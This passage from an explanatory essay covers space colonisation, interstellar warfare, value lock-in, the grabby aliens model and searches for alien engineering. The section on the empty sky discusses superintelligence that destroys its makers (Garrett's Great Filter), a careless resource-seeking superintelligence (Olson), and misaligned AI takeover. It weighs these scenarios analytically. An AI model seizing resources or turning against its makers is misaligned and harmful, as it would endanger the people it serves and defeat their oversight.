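Torres extends the argument to other stars in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*. Torres argues that natural selection and technological enhancement would produce new species with different minds, and that their languages, religions and politics would also diverge. These species would find it increasingly hard to judge each other's intentions. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people with no common ruler would attack each other partly out of fear, and Torres expects something similar in space. Torres therefore considers every delay in colonisation desirable, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only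 long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and worries that such arguments could delay or prevent a good future in space.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) is more concerned about accumulated risk. Some disasters, such as swarms of hostile self-copying machines, might spread through a whole galaxy. Another is vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists do not know whether this is possible, or whether anyone could trigger it.

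Suppose it is possible, and each of 100 billion star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of triggering it. The combined risk is about 10% per century, so it has an even chance of happening within 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the civilisation would have to keep each system's risk below one in 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> per century. Stone concludes that an extremely capable system of government must be in place before anyone leaves.

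These arguments are strongest for colonies of people, or of AIs not designed to stay the same. Biological evolution would not change a digital mind, and a colony with good error correction need not drift as human cultures do. Stone's calculation also treats the star systems as independent. If they all ran the same carefully tested AI, and that AI would never attempt a dangerous experiment, probably none of them would. The similarity that weakens majority voting would make the civilisation safer in this case, unless the AI had failed to recognise the danger.

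A commenter on Stone's essay argues that superintelligence would come long before interstellar civilisation and would solve the problem of government. Stone replies that the first mission might leave earlier, although a faster ship could probably catch it. The colonists might then refuse to let an AI govern them.

### Attack and defence between stars

If the colonies do diverge, peace depends heavily on whether attacking is easier than defending. The only evidence comes from calculations based on known physics. In *War in space*, Wiblin explains AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two galaxies whose civilisations have already invented everything useful. Millidge finds that a well-prepared defender would have a large advantage against each of three weapons.

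A laser beam gives no warning, but it cannot change course, and the attacker has to aim it using old information. A missile travelling near the speed of light can steer towards its target, but the defender may see it coming and needs only to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, which would make it visible for thousands of years. It would then have to fight an enemy with a whole galaxy's industry.

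The galaxies in this analysis are 2.5 million light years apart, whereas neighbouring stars may be separated by only a few light years. A defender who sees a missile being launched has a warning time of

t = d(1/v − 1)

years, where d is the distance in light years and v is the missile's speed as a share of light speed.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
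|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light years | 8 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 11 years | 1 year |
| 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Lasers are also easier to focus at short range. An attacker four light years away would need a mirror about 130 kilometres across to concentrate infrared light on a target 300 kilometres wide. From 2.5 million light years away, the mirror would have to be about 80 million kilometres across. If the nearby attacker turned a third of a Sun-like star's output into a beam, it could deliver enough energy in about three weeks to pull Earth apart.

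Unlike a planet, a small habitat can dodge an attack. If it changes its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker last sees it, then eight years later it will be about 250,000 kilometres from where the attacker expects it. Wiblin therefore recommends living in billions of small habitats on unpredictable orbits. This would make a civilisation harder to hit, but it would use its star's energy less efficiently than an orderly Dyson swarm would.

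Early detection makes missiles much easier to deflect. At 90% of light speed, a missile covers the last light hour in 4,000 seconds, so a defender who reached it at that distance would have to push it sideways at 250 metres per second to make it miss by 1,000 kilometres. A defender who reached it a light month away would need to push it at only about a third of a metre per second. But the missile could correct its course until it ran out of fuel, and the attacker could send a great many at once.

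*Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009) reaches the much gloomier conclusion that the inhabitants of a star system might not see an attack in time, could not strike back and might never learn who was responsible. Branwen and Wiblin disagree partly because they consider different targets. Branwen's victims are vulnerable to asteroids that can shatter planets, while Wiblin's best-prepared defenders no longer depend on planets. Wiblin agrees that humanity is currently very exposed, because it lives on one planet whose orbit is easy to predict.

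The physics is also uncertain. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* disputes several steps in Millidge's analysis. For example, Millidge suggests hiding habitats behind a black hole, but the black hole's gravity would bend and focus the laser light. Millidge's main conclusion may still hold, according to the paper.

Deudney's fears are therefore most plausible inside the Solar System, where a government could supervise the colonies but they would be close enough to attack each other by surprise. Distance would protect colonies around far-off stars. Colonies around neighbouring stars may be in the most danger, because they are too far apart to govern each other but close enough to attack.

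Vacuum decay would make all such defences useless. Stone expects destruction to overpower defence at the limits of technology, just as nuclear weapons can destroy in an hour a country that took centuries to build. But states with nuclear weapons have often deterred each other, and vacuum decay would kill whoever triggered it, so the danger would come from an accident or from someone who wanted to end everything. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering.

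### Early choices that last without lock-in

If star systems are easy to defend, how the first settlers divide them could matter for billions of years. MacAskill compares several ways of doing this. If each system goes to whoever arrives first, the most powerful groups at the time will get most of them. An auction would favour the richest. A formal scheme could be fairer, but only if its designers chose good rules. Owners might later trade systems or give them away, but the first division would still strongly influence the final one.

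MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" to describe effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is.

How long an early advantage lasts depends on how fast values drift. Suppose 90% of star systems start with one set of values and 10% with another, and each system has a 1% chance of switching to the other set every million years. The larger group has 89% of systems after a million years, 70% after 35 million and 55% after 100 million. If drift were a thousand times slower, the fall to 55% would take 100 billion years.

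Rulers could also begin with a modest amount of stability and add to it. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods would last more than a million years. If the government had a 10% chance of falling in each period, it would have a 17% chance of surviving them all. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, its chance would be 81%. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable.

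MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and it depends on AI causing very rapid technological change. History offers little support, since societies have changed constantly. MacAskill replies that constant change can still end, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. New technology has been one of the main causes of change, and it would stop being one if there were nothing important left to invent.

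An institution could also protect people's ability to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making it stable against everything except chosen sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would need many of the same safeguards as one that preserved a fixed set of values. Across the Galaxy, though, a vote could take 200,000 years to announce and count, so each star system would have to hold its own votes, and colonies that began with identical constitutions could choose very different futures.

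## What happens when separate expanding civilisations meet

Colonies founded from Earth would share a history, but a civilisation that spread between galaxies might also meet one that began elsewhere. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when this could happen from three observations: the timing of evolution on Earth, the date humans appeared, and a sky with no visible signs of artificial alteration.

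### The grabby civilisations model

In their model, grabby civilisations begin at random places, visibly change the space they take and keep others from arising there. They all expand in every direction at the same constant speed, and each stops only where it meets another. The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps in evolution, the rate at which grabby civilisations begin, and the speed at which they expand.

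The idea of hard steps comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 he proposed that life on the way to intelligence must pass through a few steps so improbable that each would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the first complex cells are possible examples. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to

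T<sup>n</sup>.

If intelligent life requires n unlikely steps, then on the rare planets where all of them happen within the habitable period T, the average gap between steps is T/(n + 1). Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

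If a civilisation requires six hard evolutionary steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. Some stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future, and humans look strangely early. In the model, this is explained by the fact that if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises independently has to do so before then.

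Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate how often grabby civilisations begin. They assume that humans have some chance of starting one within ten million years, and that our place and time are typical for such a start. At a much higher rate, grabby civilisations would have filled the universe before humans appeared, and at a much lower rate, most would start long after today. The date is evidence even if humans never expand, just as people on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without actually jumping.

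The faster a civilisation expands, the less warning observers have before it arrives. An observer a billion light years away would see a civilisation for a billion years before it arrived if it spread at half of light speed, but for only 10 million years if it spread at 99%. Slow civilisations would therefore fill large parts of most observers' skies, while fast ones would usually arrive soon after they became visible. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed.

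"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (Hanson et al., 2021) estimates that expanding civilisations already occupy 40–50% of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is less than 1% of the 4.13 billion that the fastest probes considered by Armstrong and Sandberg could reach, so neighbours might limit a civilisation from Earth far more than the physical limits on travel would.

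The weakest part of the model may be the hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were none. Complex cells, animals and humans may each have evolved fairly predictably once Earth's surface environment became suitable for them. A step that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable, because other lineages that took it could have died out. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. But if they are right, humans may not be early, and the grabby model was meant to explain why humans are early.

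### Where the borders would fall

Suppose two civilisations start at the same moment, a billion light years apart, and each spreads at half the speed of light. If space did not expand, their frontiers would meet after a billion years, halfway between their origins. Probes at the leading edge could first detect the other civilisation about 333 million years before contact. Observers on each home planet would see the other civilisation begin to expand only as the frontiers met, and news of the meeting would take another 500 million years to reach them.

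The border in this case is a flat plane. If one civilisation has a head start of L years, the border consists of the points where

r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub> = vL,

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the distances in light years from the older and younger civilisations' origins, and v is the speed of both as a share of light speed. This surface is a hyperboloid, which curves round the younger civilisation like a bowl. With a head start of 200 million years, the older civilisation in the example would hold 550 million of the billion light years between them.

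Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, accounts for how the expansion of space limits a civilisation's reach. Olson assumes that probes regain their speed at each galaxy they settle. At half the speed of light, they could reach galaxies that are now up to about 8.4 billion light years away. Two such civilisations starting now more than about 16.7 billion light years apart would therefore never meet.

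Olson then asks what a young civilisation would lose if it saw an older one just as it was about to expand. The table applies Olson's formulas to an older civilisation that appears three billion light years away, at the start of its expansion. Both civilisations have the same top speed.

| Speed of both civilisations | Younger one's final volume, in cubic billions of light years | Share of what it would have had alone |
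|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 290 | 55% |
| 60% | 1,150 | 27% |
| 75% | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 120 | 0.6% |

Better technology helps the younger civilisation only until expansion speeds reach about 75% of light speed. Above that, its rival gains more. The light that reveals the older civilisation has been travelling for billions of years, and at 99% of light speed the older civilisation's frontier is close behind it. Distance protects the younger civilisation only slightly. Even if the older one began very nearby by cosmic standards, the younger one's share would be (1 − v)/2, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. At 60% of light speed that share is 20%, compared with 27% in the table.

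Two visible rivals could trap a young civilisation, so that it would meet a border in every direction. If the rivals appeared three billion light years away and at right angles to each other in the sky, this would happen at expansion speeds above 76% of light speed. If they were on opposite sides of the sky, 29% would be enough.

### What contact could bring

Olson assumes that civilisations neither share nor fight over resources, so the first to reach a galaxy keeps it. Probes could fill a galaxy faster than they could reach the next one, so hardly any galaxy would have two owners when the frontiers met. Whether the borders then stayed fixed would depend on how well each side could defend itself. Millidge's analysis suggests that a well-prepared galaxy could resist an attack from another galaxy, but a galaxy on the border might face several hostile neighbours at once, so the defender's advantage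 would also have to hold against superior numbers.

War requires at least one side to expect a gain. The older civilisation would have little technological advantage if both had invented everything useful long before they met. An attack would be more attractive if one side had kept a weapon secret, or if it had linear preferences and thought it could capture galaxies before the defenders used up their resources.

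Trade requires the two sides to want different things and to have a way to enforce a bargain. They would probably not ship much matter between galaxies, since each would already have plenty nearby. They could exchange promises about how each would use its own territory, as well as information, which takes few resources to send. If both had already discovered all of physics, the most valuable information might be history, art and records of life that had evolved elsewhere.

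A merger would be the hardest to arrange. The two civilisations would have to agree on a combined goal, and their colonies would have to adopt it. In the example with equal starts, a proposal sent home from the border would take 500 million years to arrive, and the reply would take just as long. Colonies at the border would therefore need authority to make the agreement themselves. A civilisation that had locked in its values might have denied them that authority.

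Contact may be easier to predict if each civilisation is uniform. Olson suggests that a superintelligent singleton with a simple goal might behave much the same everywhere, so game theory would be useful for predicting its behaviour. If values had drifted instead, thousands of border colonies might make different choices, leading to peace in one region and war in another.

### What the empty sky says about AI

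In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where the aliens were. A single expanding civilisation has had time to reach us, since even slow probes could have crossed our galaxy many times by now. Hanson later gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever stops dead matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads across a galaxy. As Mills and colleagues recount, Hanson listed nine essential steps in this development, eight of which Earth has already passed. If the filter is the remaining step, humanity will probably fail at it too.

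AI is one candidate for that last step. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that civilisations typically build superintelligence before they can support themselves on several planets, and that it destroys them. They would then last only 100 to 200 years after becoming detectable. Garrett calculates, using optimistic figures for how often intelligent life arises, that only one or two detectable civilisations would exist in our galaxy at any time. This would explain why radio searches have found none.

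This explains the silence only if the AI disappears too. A superintelligence that killed its makers could still build probes, and Garrett agrees that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. Olson starts from a similar point but predicts the opposite. Even if alien species had no interest in worldly gain, some might carelessly build a superintelligence that wanted resources. Such accidents would be "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe".

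Garrett's figures imply that one new technological civilisation appears in our galaxy per century, or 50 million in the past five billion years. If only one in a million had produced an AI that filled the galaxy, this would have happened 50 times. AI could therefore be the filter only if it almost always destroyed itself along with its makers, stayed near home, or expanded without leaving obvious traces. Garrett describes one way both could die, in which AI-controlled weapons start a nuclear war before superintelligence exists, but this would have to happen almost everywhere.

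If advanced AI usually leads to visible expansion, whoever controls it, then very few civilisations near us can have developed it, since we see no sign of any. We can't infer from this whether AI takeovers are common or rare, because an AI that stayed loyal to its makers could help them expand just as visibly as one that took over.

Using the grabby model, Hanson and colleagues calculate that there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. For one to be active now, the ratio must be above ten million, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years. Since the model does not distinguish between biological and machine expansion, anyone who believes in such neighbours should think it very unlikely that either humans or their AIs will spread far.

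### How likely it is that we are alone

The absence of visible alien civilisations needs no special explanation if intelligent life is rare enough. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this absence seems puzzling mainly because people estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses and ignore how uncertain each guess is.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of intelligent life arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilisations on average. The chance of it having none would be about 4 × 10<sup>-44</sup>. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several low values together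 can make life extremely rare.

The real uncertainty is much larger, especially about how easily life begins. Before taking into account the lack of evidence for other civilisations, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at 52% for our galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking it into account raises the chance to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe. The low figures are based only on the failure to find radio signals from nearby stars. The high figures are based on the assumption that a civilisation able to spread would have settled our part of the galaxy by now.

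The lack of any sign of other civilisations is also a poor reason to expect our own destruction. It lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, but lowers the median estimate of how long a civilisation lasts by a factor of two at most. It would be more worrying if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps towards a civilisation to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that began independently on Mars, for instance, could be bad news about our future.

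### Arguments from our own existence

These estimates give no extra weight to universes with many observers, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for universes that contain many observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist.

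Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that the likelihood of other grabby civilisations depends heavily on the choice of anthropic assumption. Under the self-indication assumption, it is almost certain that many will exist in the region that light from Earth could ever reach. Under one version of the self-sampling assumption, there is about an 85% chance that none will, though this result reverses for someone who is certain that planets around very long-lived stars can support advanced life. Even under the self-indication assumption, one scenario that fits the evidence well gives only a one in 20 million chance that light from a grabby civilisation will reach Earth in the next century.

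*Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that if even a few civilisations fill whole galaxies, most observers should belong to one of them, and so should we. Since we don't, the paper concludes that either almost no civilisations grow so large or something is wrong with this way of reasoning.

In June 2026, Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, offered a simpler model without hard steps. The name refers to Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who argued that aliens must be absent from our galaxy because their probes would have reached us by now. Kipping imagines an "infection", such as a wave of self-replicating probes, that spreads between galaxies and prevents new observers from appearing. The share of the universe it has filled is

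f = 1 − e<sup>−kλ</sup>,

where λ is the rate at which infections start in each galaxy and k depends on their speed and on when they could first begin. If they travel at 10% of light speed and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of the universe is full by now if one galaxy in a million has ever started one. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough.

The universe goes from mostly empty to almost full over a narrow range of rates at which expanding civilisations appear. If a given rate fills half of the universe, ten times that rate would fill 99.9% of it, and a tenth would fill only 7%. If misaligned AIs often became expanding civilisations, almost no galaxy can have produced a misaligned AI, unless we happen to live in a rare region that none of them has reached.

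That exception is difficult to rule out. Observers can exist only in gaps, so Kipping accepts that under the self-sampling assumption we can infer little from our existence about how full the universe is. Under the self-indication assumption, the most likely universe is about 63% full, because civilisations arise there at a high rate but still have room to do so. The grabby model gives a similar figure, 40–50%, by different reasoning.

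The infections in Kipping's model need not be visible, so the model also constrains some kinds of quiet expansion. It does not constrain Ivliev's probes, because they avoid living worlds and would let new civilisations develop. Ivliev argues that the failure to find galaxy-scale energy use suggests conspicuous civilisations are rare, but provides little evidence about quiet ones.

### Searches for large-scale engineering

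Astronomers search for Dyson swarms mainly by looking for their infrared waste heat. Warm dust also gives off infrared light, so every candidate needs follow-up observations.

In 2024 the Swedish-led Project Hephaistos selected seven Dyson sphere candidates from about five million stars within 1,000 light years. All were small red stars with more infrared light than expected. The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of them in 2025, and Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star. The earlier telescope's images had been too blurred to separate star from galaxy. A companion paper, also called *Project Hephaistos* (2026), now gives background galaxies as the leading explanation for all seven candidates and three more. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*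 (2026) reports radio sources near three of the original stars and cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to explain all seven by chance.

Other astronomers search whole galaxies. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (August 2026), Curtis, Rowland and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 nearby galaxies to look for unexplained heat, and found none. To test the method, they added simulated swarms to the data and could detect those that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies that form few stars. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. An earlier survey covered about 100,000 objects but could rule out only swarms that captured at least 50–80% of the light.

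Searches for radio signals reach further. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies gives off artificial radio waves with a total power comparable to a galaxy's starlight. But a civilisation might use that much energy without broadcasting any of it.

These results are strongest as evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion near us. They are much weaker evidence against the grabby model, because a fast civilisation would be visible only briefly before it arrived. A sample of 129 nearby galaxies also provides little evidence about civilisations that begin in about one galaxy in a million. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that searches far beyond our galaxy could test the grabby hypothesis. Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about ten million galaxies that telescopes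 have already observed in infrared. Hanson and colleagues suggest looking for enormous circular arcs across the sky, which might mark the borders of occupied regions if those regions look only slightly different from empty ones.
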